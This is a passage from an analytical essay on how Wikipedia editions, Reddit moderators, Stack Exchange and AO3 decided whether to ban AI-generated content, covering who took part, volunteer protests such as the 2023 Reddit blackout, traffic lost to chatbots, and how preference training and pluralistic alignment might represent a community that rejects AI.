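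The small number is less of a problem than it looks. If the 46 editors had been a random sample, a result of 44 to 2 would make it very likely that more than 85% of all active editors supported the guideline. But the editors chose to take part, and those angry about AI text probably had more reason to do so. If all editors were evenly split, supporters would have to have been 22 times as likely as opponents to take part. This seems unlikely, though some opponents may have stayed away once they saw which way the discussion was going. The result is good evidence about editors who follow debates on rules, weaker evidence about other editors, and no evidence about readers.

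### Open to anyone who turns up

Wikipedia's defenders can reply that anyone can take part in a request for comment (RfC), and that it was never meant to be an election, so one person with a good objection can matter more than ten who agree with each other.

Editors can also reverse the decision. Any editor can propose a different rule, and editors replaced the November 2025 guideline after only four months. If AI models learn to match claims to sources reliably, somebody can open a new RfC and point to the evidence. Reversibility is probably the best part of the defence, since a rule about a fast-changing technology should be easy to change.

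The ban on AI text affects who will be around to change it. A newcomer whose first article is deleted because a chatbot wrote it may never come back to argue for a looser rule. Editors who dislike AI text have no such reason to leave. Over several years, support for the ban among active editors could grow without anyone changing their mind.

Wikipedia also limits openness by forbidding canvassing, which includes recruiting outsiders to sway its content. In June 2026, editors banned Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, for calling on followers elsewhere to influence the site (404 Media, *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*). Sanger had been trying to start a project on "intellectual diversity". Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) defends the ban, arguing that the rules allowed the draft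 project but not the way Sanger promoted it.

The rule against canvassing is reasonable, because without it anyone with a million followers could win any argument on Wikipedia. But it also makes it hard to involve people who do not already edit, even when a decision affects them. Someone who thought the AI ban was bad for readers could not ask thousands of readers to come and say so.

The people who do turn up have particular experiences of AI. WikiProject AI Cleanup helped Lebleu with the proposal, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026). The project had more than 200 registered volunteers, over four times the number of people who took sides on the guideline. These volunteers know more than anyone about the damage AI text does, and they have to repair it, which is a strong reason to listen to them. But they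 mostly see the bad cases. They have no reason to notice an editor who uses a chatbot and checks every sentence, so they will tend to underestimate how often people use it well.

Experienced editors do not all agree either. The editor with 16 years' experience who described in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* being wrongly accused of using AI calls the English and German rules "extreme AI-purity policies".

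Consensus can also work badly for people who are poorly represented among editors. *Editorial decision-making on Wikipedia* (Macià, Fernández and Ferran Ferrer, 2025) studied gender bias in editors' decisions and concluded that resistance and a lack of consensus kept gender-diverse identities invisible. When editors cannot agree, things usually stay as they are, which benefits some people more than others. Disagreement also preserved the status quo on AI, but there the effect was permissive. Editors failed to agree on a general policy in January 2024, which left AI text largely unregulated for another year and a half while volunteers went on cleaning it up.

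### What readers might say

Readers far outnumber the people in these discussions. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* cites more than 250 million views a day. Although one person can account for many views, hardly any readers can have known about the RfC.

Editors can speak for readers on some questions better than on others. Nearly all readers presumably want the footnotes to support the text, and editors are much better than readers at checking whether they do. On that question, 46 experienced editors may serve readers well without consulting them. But some editors also want Wikipedia to stay human-written even if machines become equally accurate, and editing an encyclopedia doesn't give them special knowledge of whether readers care about that.

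A survey of readers could help. In small trials, the Wikimedia Foundation asked people whether they found AI summaries useful, but their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept AI-written articles. A better survey would show a random sample of readers the kinds of errors that Wiki Education found, explain how long volunteers need to correct them, and ask whether an unreliable article is better than none. Readers would not be doing the checking, so their answers need not decide the matter, but editors would have some evidence of what readers want.

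### The German vote

German Wikipedia's editors decided on an AI ban through a vote open to regular contributors. The "opinion poll", as the edition calls it, ended on 15 February 2026 with 208 votes for a ban and 108 against. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) quotes the central rule: "All contributors are expected to write their own encyclopedic texts."

| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
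|---|---|---|
| Decision | March 2026 | February 2026 |
| Method | Discussion, closed by an uninvolved editor | Vote among regular contributors |
| Result | 44 to 2 (96% in favour) | 208 to 108 (66% in favour) |
| Participants as a share of active users in March 2024 | About 1 in 2,700 | About 1 in 56 |
| Where the rule applies | Articles | Articles and discussion pages |

By this measure, turnout was nearly 50 times higher on the German edition. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Knowledge is human* says that about 37,000 volunteers work on German Wikipedia in an average month, 5,000 of them especially active. The 316 voters were less than 1% of all the volunteers and about 6% of the especially active ones, who are probably the fairer comparison because only regular contributors could vote.

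Far more people took part on the German edition than on the English one, but the German result is weaker evidence that most contributors wanted the rule they got. If German supporters were only about twice as likely to vote as opponents, opinion among all contributors would have been evenly split. That could easily have happened if people who were fed up with AI text paid more attention to the poll.

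The wording probably explains some of the difference. The German ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, it also prohibits tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one. Contributors may not copy a chatbot's suggested phrasing except to correct spelling and grammar. They may use AI for research if they evaluate what it finds, and to translate from other editions if they check the translations fully. AI-generated images are allowed only in exceptional cases, after a discussion.

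Even some supporters thought the ban went too far by covering discussion pages, so the 208 votes do not mean that 208 people wanted every part of it. Someone who wanted to keep AI out of articles but saw no harm in polishing a comment with a chatbot had to decide which view mattered more.

The vote was mainly about how volunteers should write, but the ban also stops contributors from citing recognisably AI-generated texts. heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* pointed out that many reputable scientific journals now let researchers use LLMs to prepare manuscripts if they disclose it. If contributors applied the rule strictly, readers could lose references to sound research because the researchers used an LLM to write it up.

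Opponents thought such a far-reaching decision should require a two-thirds majority. The ban fell just short of that, and would have reached it if three of the opponents among the 316 voters had changed sides. A higher threshold makes some sense for a rule that can make people lose their accounts. But opponents asked for it while voting was still under way, and it would have let a third of the voters keep a practice that made work for the rest. A simple majority was a defensible way to decide, but with so many against, it was sensible to be cautious about enforcement, and the policy allows blocks only when the evidence is very clear.

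Opponents also doubted that anyone could enforce the ban, and one called it "well-intentioned" but unworkable without methods of detection. Others thought contributors should judge a text by its quality, not by how it was produced. A discussion like those on English Wikipedia might have given these arguments more weight than 108 votes did. An editor closing an RfC with that many reasoned objections could well have found no consensus, as happened there in January 2024. English Wikipedia's editors reached near-unanimity partly because they proposed a more limited rule.

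### One mission, different rules

Spanish Wikipedia may have gone even further. Engadget reports that it has banned LLMs completely, with no exceptions for translation or for refining an editor's own writing. This is hard to accept without seeing the Spanish rule itself, because even the German ban, which its critics consider extreme, allows checked translations and spelling corrections.

Research on the Spanish edition makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it. In *Ediciones automáticas en Wikipedia en español*, Obregón and Candela (2026) examined bots there from 2005 to 2026, using authorisation requests and the bots' edit records. They found that contributors had mostly used bots for maintenance and had limited and carefully regulated the automatic creation of articles. A community with that history might well be strict about LLMs. But bots and chatbots raise different questions.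 For example, a contributor who corrects their grammar with an LLM is not creating articles automatically.

Other editions have been more welcoming. Since April 2025, Korean Wikipedia's contributors have had WikiVault, a tool that uses AI to help them translate and write articles in Wikipedia's style. Wikimedia Deutschland describes it as very popular. Its inventor, Ykhwong, calls it a "starting assistant" and says it does not replace editors. A contributor to the edition in Kannada, a language of southern India, called AI-assisted writing a "game changer" but warned that checking the facts takes a long time. However, that is only one contributor's recommendation, and a tool can be popular without the community having decided to allow it.

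Wikipedia's language editions had disagreed about machine-made articles long before ChatGPT. A program called Lsjbot wrote more than 450,000 articles for the Swedish edition, almost half of its total in 2013. It later wrote about six million for the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. That edition had only 142 active users in March 2024. Zanotti found that bots had made 99% of its edits, compared with less than 20% on the English and German editions. Among the eight large editions in the comparison, those with more contributors generally relied less on bots.

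This suggests that the differences are partly practical. German Wikipedia passed three million articles in 2025 and has thousands of regular contributors, so it can do without machine-written articles more easily than an edition with a few dozen volunteers. A small edition that refuses a machine-written article may have no article on that subject for years.

Small editions also have the fewest people to catch mistakes. Greenlandic Wikipedia had too few to keep up with a growing number of incorrect AI translations. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, eventually put the whole project up for discussion, and it has since closed. Wehr was not a native speaker of Greenlandic, so one of the most drastic decisions any edition has faced began with someone from outside the language community. Wehr's judgement may still have been right, but when hardly anyone who speaks a language takes part in its edition,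 a "community" decision can involve very few of its speakers.

The shared mission of spreading free knowledge does not by itself require or rule out a ban. Some of the variation between editions makes sense, because they have different numbers of volunteers and different gaps to fill. Some of it may only reflect who took part in the decision and whether they counted votes or weighed arguments. Readers in Berlin and Seoul have much the same interest in accurate articles, but they had little say in how their editions try to provide them.

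### Moderators who nobody elected

On Reddit, moderators, whom members do not elect, can ban AI-generated content on their own. They may consult members first, but they do not have to.

Lloyd and colleagues found AI rules in 1.2% of the subreddits they studied, a total that includes many with no published rules. Among the 99,969 English-language subreddits that had rules in November 2024, 4,251, or about 4%, had one on AI. The researchers used an LLM to help label the rules, after comparing its labels with their own.

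These rules most often covered AI-generated images, and moderators most often cited quality and authenticity as their reasons. Subreddits where people share things they have made were the most likely to have such rules. The figures therefore show more about people who post drawings than about people who exchange knowledge in writing.

Support groups were less likely to have a rule on AI, which is surprising because people who write about an illness or a bereavement usually want answers from somebody who has lived through something similar. Moderators there may not have noticed AI comments, or may have been reluctant to accuse a distressed person of being a machine. Some may have thought that their existing rules covered the problem. The lack of a rule does not mean that members have agreed to AI.

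A rule also does not prove that members wanted it, because the researchers could collect only what moderators had published. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators in the summer of 2023 to find out why they made such rules (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2025). They recruited participants by writing to 60 subreddits, starting with the largest, and through social media and other moderators. Together, the 15 moderated more than 100 subreddits, which ranged from fewer than ten members to more than 32 million.

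The moderators had three main worries. They thought AI content was often badly written, wrong or off-topic. They feared it would damage relationships between members, who came to talk to people. They also expected it to make existing kinds of misbehaviour more common and more sophisticated, which would add to their work. Some considered AI completely opposed to what their subreddit was for. Others acknowledged its benefits, and a few thought AI posts were no worse than other unwanted posts once they had made the rules clear.

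The researchers interviewed only moderators who restricted AI, not those who welcomed it or had never thought about it, and they did not intend the group to represent Reddit as a whole. The interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, so they record early fears. They are good evidence of why some moderators refused AI, but they do not show how many members agreed with those moderators.

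Some of the moderators' reasons are easier to justify on members' behalf than others. Members of a history forum presumably want correct answers, so moderators don't need to ask them about that. Moderators also have a fair claim to limit their own unpaid work. But it is harder to know whether members feel cheated when a well-informed answer turns out to come from a chatbot. Researchers have surveyed Reddit users about what they value in their communities, so moderators of a large subreddit could reasonably ask their members about this too.

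In April 2026 the forum r/programming introduced a trial ban on AI-related posts, which it later replaced with rules about quality. A trial is a good way for unelected moderators to make a controversial rule, because members can see its effects before it becomes permanent. Rules about quality avoid some of the arguments over detection, since a moderator can remove a poor post without proving that a machine wrote it. But these rules would not satisfy members who object to AI even when the result is good.

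Reddit users who dislike a subreddit's rules can leave and start another under the same account. This gives moderators' decisions some legitimacy, which may be enough for a forum with 200 members. It gives them much less in a subreddit with 32 million, because a new one starts with no audience. On Stack Overflow, contributors elect their moderators and could vote the announcement of the ChatGPT ban up or down. Voting takes less thought than writing an argument, but it let thousands of people show whether they supported a decision that a few moderators had made.

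### When the archive and its writers disagreed

In 2023, Betsy Rosenblatt's favourable remarks about AI made many writers on Archive of Our Own (AO3) question whose side its host, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), was on. The OTW then declined to ban AI-written stories, although many of the writers who spoke up wanted a ban.

The OTW based this on its principle of "maximum inclusiveness", under which AO3 tries to preserve every kind of fanwork, not just the best or most popular. Fans built AO3 after commercial sites deleted stories that somebody found offensive, so its founders were wary of letting anyone decide which stories deserved a place. An AI-written story could still break other rules, such as the one against spam.

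Many writers thought the principle of inclusiveness was meant to protect fans, and that a machine was not a fan. They saw fan fiction as something people make for each other, and they did not want programs trained on their stories to fill the archive with imitations. The OTW would reply that a person who asks a chatbot for a story about their favourite characters may be a fan too. The two sides disagreed about what a fanwork is, and neither could settle that by appealing to inclusiveness.

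It is hard to say how many writers opposed the decision. Angry comments under an announcement come from people who felt strongly enough to comment. Anyone who had posted an AI-written story had good reason to keep quiet while others were demanding resignations. The small petition that later asked AO3 to hire coders was about scraping, so its signatures do not measure how many people wanted AI-written stories banned.

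The objectors could do little through AO3's formal procedures. The OTW has to consult users only when it changes its terms, and it was not changing them. Writers who wanted a ban would have had to persuade the board to propose one or elect a different board. But only a small fraction of AO3's users are paying members with a vote, and the 2026 election was uncontested.

Even if a large majority had opposed AI-written stories, the OTW's decision to allow them would not have been clearly wrong. AO3's users do not have to check one another's stories, so an AI-written story makes much less work for them than an AI-written article makes for Wikipedia's editors. AI-written stories mainly make it harder for users to find the stories they want, and clear labels could reduce that problem if people used them honestly. AO3 also exists partly to protect stories that most of its users would rather not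 read, and it could not protect them if it banned stories whenever enough people objected.

The OTW can defend its decision by citing its mission, but it cannot claim to speak for its writers without asking them. It could ask a random sample of registered users, including people who only read, whether they want AI-written stories banned, labelled or left alone. The board would not have to follow the results, but it would learn whether most users are hostile to these stories and its decision protects a minority, or whether a few hundred angry comments did not represent the opinion of millions.

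## Does refusal change what happens?

A community can most easily carry out a refusal when it doesn't need outside help. English Wikipedia's editors delete AI-written articles themselves, so their ban took effect without a decision by the Wikimedia Foundation. In the disputes below, volunteers wanted a host or another company to change what it was doing, and the results were much more mixed.

| Dispute | What volunteers wanted | What they could withhold | What they got | Whether it lasted |
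|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit blackout, 2023 | Cheaper data access, so that independent apps could survive | Access to their subreddits | Exemptions for moderation tools and some accessibility apps | Reddit plans to end public access in March 2027 |
| Stack Exchange strike, 2023 | An end to the new AI policy and a say in later ones | Moderation, spam detection, answers | A compromise on AI posts, advance notice of policies, free data | The AI ban did; the promise on data only partly |
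| AO3 and AI-written stories, 2023 | A ban | Their own stories | No ban | – |
| Stack Overflow's OpenAI deal, 2024 | Credit, payment or a veto | Their old answers, which moderators restored | No change to the deal | – |
| AO3 dataset, 2025 | Removal from Hugging Face | Nothing that Hugging Face needed | Hugging Face disabled it | Yes, but a copy stayed up in Russia |
| Wikipedia's AI summaries, 2025 | Cancellation | Goodwill and future editing | A pause within two days | Staff later called the pause indefinite |
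| Mozilla's Japanese translations, 2025 | Control over the translation program | Translation work | An invitation to a meeting | The volunteers' leader had already resigned |

Seven disputes are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a fair sample, because a host that quietly drops an unpopular plan rarely makes the news. Still, Wu and colleagues point out that the concessions communities win from platforms have often been temporary, and volunteers on Reddit and Stack Exchange have since lost part of what they won in 2023.

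### The Reddit blackout

On 18 April 2023 Reddit, Inc. announced that it would charge for heavy use of its application programming interface (API), which outside programs use to read the site and post to it. The API had been free since 2008, and AI developers had used it to collect training text. Chief executive Steve Huffman told the *New York Times* that "the Reddit corpus of data is really valuable" and that the company did not need to give all that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. He promised that access would stay free for academic researchers and people who built moderation tools.

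The charges did the most damage to a different group, the independent developers of Reddit phone apps. Reddit had been slow to make its own app, and many users preferred the independent ones. The most popular, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users, according to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025). Reddit would charge $0.24 per 1,000 requests above a free allowance. Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, calculated that this could cost him $20 million a year.

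That is about $22 a year for each daily user. A subscription might have covered it, and a few apps, such as Narwhal and Relay, survived by charging users. But Selig learned the price on 31 May, a month before the charges began, and on 8 June he announced that Apollo would close.

Moderators objected because many of them used these apps to moderate. The moderators of r/Blind, a subreddit for people with impaired sight, said they would no longer be able to moderate from a phone because the official app worked badly with software that reads the screen aloud.

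On 12 June almost 7,000 subreddits closed to the public, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science. The count comes from *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which reports on an experiment that was running on Reddit that month. Reddit briefly crashed. Google's search results also got worse because many useful answers were on closed pages, and a Google executive admitted to staff that users were "not quite happy".

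The organisers had planned a 48-hour protest, but many subreddits stayed closed longer. Reddit's staff urged moderators to reopen and warned that the company could replace those who refused. Some gave in. r/Art reopened but accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver, and other subreddits labelled themselves as adult content to keep advertisements off their pages. Reddit removed some of the moderators who did this. On 21 July it took over r/malefashionadvice, where people had been pushing to move to Discord and Substack.

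The protesters won little. Reddit exempted non-commercial apps for disabled users, including RedReader and Dystopia, and repeated that moderation tools would stay free. Jim Salter, a technology writer and moderator, said he did not know of "anyone at all" who used the kind of moderation app that Reddit had exempted. Reddit kept the charges, and Apollo and several other apps shut down on 30 June.

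Waltenberger and colleagues measured how many people left. They identified 9,125 users who had posted in the subreddits of six independent apps and followed their comments from January to November 2023. An average of 3,263 of these users were active each day before the protests and 2,548 afterwards, a fall of 22%. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so. But the researchers found no discernible effect on the total number of comments in the ten subreddits most popular with the group.

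The paper describes the 22% as users who left permanently, which is a slight overstatement because some may have stayed and commented less often. About six of the group a day were already making their last comment before the shutdown. But the shutdown clearly mattered, since 331 of them made their last comment on 30 June. The researchers counted comments but did not assess their quality, so some subreddits may still have become worse. A moderator of r/AccidentalRenaissance, which collects photographs that look like Renaissance paintings, complained to *Ars Technica* that Reddit had ignored the old team's knowledge of art history when it looked for replacements, and that the pictures there were now "Not Renaissance".

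The few exemptions may not survive either. In September 2026 Reddit announced that it would end public access to the API in March 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, reports that moderation bots and research projects will have to move to Reddit's developer platform or sign an agreement with the company. Only a month earlier, Reddit had promised in a post to "continue to support limited public API access".

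Reddit also chose 13 November as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in other software, and again gave scraping as the reason. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a moderator who had no other way of finding out about posts in certain subreddits. To soften the change, Reddit is paying developers $1,000 for each eligible app they move, from a $1 million fund that can cover 1,000 apps. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered.

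The 2023 Reddit protest would not have kept the site's posts out of AI training even if it had fully succeeded. The protesters wanted cheap access for apps. Reddit wanted AI developers to pay, and eight months after the blackout it announced that Google would pay.

### What the moderators' work was worth

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates that Reddit's moderators did at least $3.4 million worth of work in 2020. The researchers obtained private logs from 126 subreddits, which recorded more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people, such as removing a post or banning a user. The logs show only when each action ended, so the researchers took the time since the moderator's previous action as its length and treated any gap of more than a minute as a break. They then used a statistical model to estimate the total for the whole site,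 466 hours a day. They valued this time at $20 an hour, the median rate for American freelancers who do similar work.

The true figure is higher, because the logs don't record moderators answering members' messages or discussing difficult cases. The subreddits were also not a random sample, since their moderators had agreed to share the logs or had already made them public.

The estimate is weak evidence of the moderators' power, because 466 hours a day is the work of only about 80 people on a 40-hour week. At $6 an hour, the rate the researchers found for freelancers in the Philippines, it would cost about $1 million a year. Reddit's advertising revenue was $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in the estimated $3.4 million in about nine hours. The site has grown since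 2020, and the moderators' work presumably has too, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

Wages are a poor measure of the moderators' bargaining power, which depends on how much Reddit would lose if they stopped working. A site full of spam and abuse could lose advertisers worth hundreds of times the moderators' notional pay. Eighty newcomers also could not know the customs of thousands of subreddits.

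Moderators had trouble turning that potential loss into a real one. Most of them cared about their subreddits and didn't want them to fill with spam, so they closed them instead, but Reddit could reopen a closed subreddit by appointing somebody else. Half of the moderators in the sample also spent ten seconds a day or less moderating, while the busiest tenth did 68% of the work. A stoppage would therefore do little harm unless that tenth joined in, and they are probably the people most attached to their subreddits. Moderators often burn out and quit, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Gray Area* (2026), so Reddit's communities are used to replacing them.

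Software may weaken moderators' position further. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, a tool that uses LLMs to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. It is optional, and moderators choose whether it removes posts or only flags them. Many will welcome the help. But in a future blackout, Reddit could use it to enforce the rules of subreddits whose moderators had walked out, at least for a while.

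### Why some hosts gave way

The Wikimedia Foundation backed down fastest, and it has good reason to fear losing its volunteers. English Wikipedia had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011 and now has just over 800, according to The Conversation's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026). The Foundation cannot simply hire more, as a company could. It also has no shareholders who expected the AI summaries to make money.

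Nonprofits do not always give way, however. The OTW depends on volunteers at least as much as the Foundation does, but it would not ban AI-written stories because it believed a ban went against its purpose. Stack Exchange, Inc., a for-profit company, did make substantial concessions to its strikers.

The Stack Exchange strikers had an advantage because their absence hurt the site at once. Spam soon stayed up for longer, and the company could not order volunteers to turn their detection tool back on. The Reddit blackout took effect just as quickly and affected far more people. But its organisers had announced that it would last two days, so the company could expect most subreddits to come back if it waited.

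The freedom to copy a site's content has helped less than one might expect. Codidact could have copied Stack Exchange's old answers under their open licence but mostly did not. Reddit's moderators had no such licence for their members' posts, so they could invite people to Discord but could not bring the archive. Most users of the apps that closed did not need another site anyway, because the official app had the same discussions. Waltenberger and colleagues think this is the main reason so few left. Copying has been more useful as a safeguard, because it let volunteers keep publishing Stack Exchange's data themselves.

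How much each organisation had to give up explains the results at least as well as any of these differences. The Foundation only had to pause a two-week trial. Stack Exchange, Inc. gave up almost nothing by letting moderators keep removing AI posts, and the removals may have made its archive more valuable to AI developers. Both concessions have held. But Stack Exchange's promise on data made it harder to sell that data, and within a year the company had found a way around much of the promise. Reddit was preparing to sell shares, and charging for data was part of the business it was offering to investors. A much longer blackout might have changed its mind, but the advertising revenue it lost in two days was less than it went on to earn from data licences.

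So volunteers can expect to win most easily on matters a host does not care much about. When a lot of money is at stake, they probably need a stoppage the host cannot wait out or an agreement it cannot quietly abandon.

### If readers leave for chatbots

Refusing AI may matter little if people stop visiting the sites. A programmer who gets working code from a chatbot has no reason to care whether Stack Overflow allows AI answers, and volunteers who keep their site free of AI text could end up with very few readers, even if the site is excellent.

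Wu and colleagues cite two studies that found generative AI had reduced activity on Stack Overflow. In one, Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow's traffic with that of other large websites from October 2021 to March 2023, and estimated that ChatGPT had reduced its daily visitors by about 12%. Users also asked fewer questions, particularly newer users. Programming forums on Reddit showed no such decline, possibly because people go there for company as well as answers. The data end before the strike, so the strike cannot have caused the decline on Stack Overflow.

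In the other study, Li and Kim found a substantial drop in the number and quality of answers, particularly among heavy users. This is compatible with a decline among newcomers, because newcomers mostly ask questions and heavy users mostly answer them. If beginners take their questions to a chatbot, experts have fewer questions to answer and less reason to come back.

Reddit is now losing search traffic too. Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reports that Huffman told investors in October that visits from search engines had fallen by more than a million a week on average that month. He blamed Google's AI search features, which answer people's questions without sending them to Reddit, and warned that daily users could drop by more than a tenth from about 130 million. Reddit's shares fell 18% that evening.

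Reddit plans to make people sign in to see most of its content, mainly to stop scraping. This refusal by the host is much more drastic than anything its moderators achieved. It may also drive away casual readers, whom Reddit is already losing. Revenue has not suffered yet, since advertising sales in the third quarter were 54% higher than a year earlier.

Wikipedia has lost readers too. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Kitson reported that in June 2026 Jimmy Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster", because the site relies on donations and does not sell advertising. That is partly right, but people give money to Wikipedia after using it, and they usually become editors after noticing a mistake in an article, so a reader who gets the same facts from a chatbot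 will do neither.

The number of contributors has not fallen so far. The Conversation reports about 40,000 on English Wikipedia, roughly the same as in 2010, though they now look after more than seven million articles. Any effect of losing readers would probably take years to appear, because today's regular editors started long before chatbots.

These figures are a serious problem for the communities, but a weaker argument against refusing AI than they seem. Stack Overflow would hardly have kept its visitors by letting members paste in ChatGPT's answers, because anyone who wants such an answer can ask ChatGPT directly and get one sooner that fits their own code. They are a stronger argument against refusing AI features such as summaries, which might have kept some readers on Wikipedia who now get their summaries elsewhere.

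### Whether human-checked text gains value

Supporters of refusal reply that a source checked by people becomes more valuable as AI text spreads, because readers and AI developers need something reliable to check it against. If that is right, editors who keep machine-written errors out of Wikipedia also protect people who ask a chatbot instead of reading Wikipedia.

AI developers' behaviour supports part of this. The Conversation notes that chatbots give more weight to clean, fairly reliable sources than to the rest of the web. But the companies that pay the Wikimedia Foundation are buying faster delivery of free articles, so their payments do not show that they would pay more for text that a person had checked. Reddit's licences are better evidence that companies will pay for text written by people, but most text on Reddit has never been checked for accuracy.

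Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, is a rough test of what readers want. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with more than 800,000 articles. Some were copied almost word for word from Wikipedia under its open licence. By early 2026 it had over 5.6 million articles. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Reviewers found citations to nonexistent sources and articles that supported conspiracy theories.

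Grokipedia attracted about 460,000 visits from the United States on its second day and around 35,000 a day two weeks later. Its search traffic grew quickly that winter, then fell sharply in February. Grok did not update the articles from late April until September 2026. Wikipedia has not lost its readers to this rival. But Grokipedia was new, politically controversial and often wrong, so its troubles are weak evidence that readers would reject an accurate encyclopedia because a machine wrote it. Chatbots, including ChatGPT, have also cited Grokipedia as a source, which suggests that AI developers do not reliably favour human-checked text even when it is free.

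Volunteers would gain bargaining power from this value only if they could withhold it. They cannot take back what developers already have, and an open licence covers whatever volunteers publish next. Wales said in June that Wikipedia was "starting to block the ones who aren't behaving themselves", but the host decides whether to block. Volunteers can only stop writing. A chatbot would then gradually become out of date on new programming languages, elections and discoveries, unless its developer got the information elsewhere, and the developer might not notice for months.

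## What would it take to align an AI system with a community?

Aligning an AI system means making it behave the way people want. This is difficult in a volunteer community because members disagree, some do far more of the work than others, and some don't want the system at all. The usual training methods can deal with disagreement about what the system should write, but they can't record that people would rather not have it.

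### How preference training works

Suppose a developer wants a model to write good summaries of encyclopedia articles. The model writes two summaries of the same article, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each summary a score that predicts people's choices. The developer then trains the first model to write summaries that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

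If one summary scores *a* and the other scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and so do scores of −50 and −51, because only the difference matters. The scale therefore has no zero point above which a summary is better than no summary. A reward model can learn which of two summaries of the dopamine article people prefer without learning anything about whether they want one there.

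Developers can partly fix this by letting people mark both summaries as bad, or by including a blank as one of the candidates. The model could then learn to produce no summary for some articles, such as heavily disputed ones. But this would happen article by article, after the host had installed the model. An editor who opposes all machine-written summaries, however good, still cannot say so. Taking part in the comparisons would help improve the system, while boycotting them would leave the data with only the views of people who object less.

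### An invented vote

In this invented example, a thousand people rank three options that an encyclopedia is considering: no AI summaries, reviewed summaries that an editor checks before publication, and automatic summaries that nobody checks.

- 100 active editors put none first, reviewed second and automatic last.
- 300 occasional editors put reviewed first, none second and automatic last.
- 600 readers put automatic first, reviewed second and none last.

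The host now needs a method of preference aggregation, which means combining many people's rankings or ratings into one decision or training signal. If everyone's first choice counts equally, automatic summaries win with 600 votes out of 1,000. If only editors vote, reviewed summaries win by 300 to 100. Suppose the active editors do 80% of the work and the occasional editors 20%. If the host weights votes by work, having no AI wins by 80% to 20%.

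The host could also use a Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first-place ranking, one for each second and none for a third. Reviewed summaries would then win with 1,300 points, ahead of automatic ones with 1,200 and no AI with 500. Ordinary preference training does something very similar. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when a developer pools comparisons from people who want different things, the reward model in effect ranks the options by Borda count.

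| Whose rankings count | Winner with "none" on the menu | Winner without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, first choices | Automatic (600 of 1,000) | Automatic (600 to 400) |
| Everyone, Borda count | Reviewed (1,300 points to 1,200) | Automatic (600 points to 400) |
| Editors only, first choices | Reviewed (300 to 100) | Reviewed (400 to 0) |
| Editors only, weighted by work | None (80% to 20%) | Reviewed (100%) |

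If the host removes the option "none", it will record the active editors as favouring reviewed summaries. It could truthfully announce that all 400 editors preferred reviewed AI to automatic AI, even though the people who do most of the work wanted neither. Editors complained of a similar fault in the Wikimedia Foundation's June 2025 survey on AI summaries.

Under the Borda count, removing "none" also moves automatic summaries from behind reviewed summaries to first place. Reviewed summaries had been ahead because 900 people ranked them above having no AI, compared with 600 for automatic summaries. So leaving out the option to refuse can affect even people who have no objection to AI.

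### If the active editors leave

The readers in this example presumably expect everything else about the encyclopedia to stay the same. But if all 100 active editors left in protest, 80% of the work would stop, though probably not all of them would go. On Reddit, about 45% of the users who publicly threatened to leave in 2023 did so, and at that rate the encyclopedia would lose 36% of its work. Readers would get automatic summaries of articles that were slowly becoming less reliable, and the summaries would repeat the articles' mistakes.

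Some readers might still want that, but nobody asked them. It would be better to ask them about the likely results, such as automatic summaries with a third less upkeep, or no summaries and the same upkeep as now. The host would have to estimate how many editors might leave, and the editors would have an incentive to exaggerate that number.

Losing editors harms readers, but that does not entitle active editors to decide everything. If it did, any group could get its way by threatening to quit. Their claim is strongest when an option depends on their labour. Reviewed summaries win easily among editors, but the people with the most time to review them voted for no AI. The 300 occasional editors can't commit the other 100 to extra unpaid work by outvoting them. Unless enough people volunteer to review, "reviewed AI" will become automatic AI with a growing backlog of unreviewed summaries.

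### Proposals for pluralistic alignment

Researchers have tried to replace the average user assumed in preference training with something closer to a real population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Suppose someone asks whether it is acceptable to polish a comment on a Wikipedia discussion page with a chatbot. A model with "Overton" pluralism sets out the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model answers from a particular point of view when told to, such as that of German Wikipedia, which bans the practice. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in the population would, so if two thirds of editors disapprove, it answers no about two thirds of the time.

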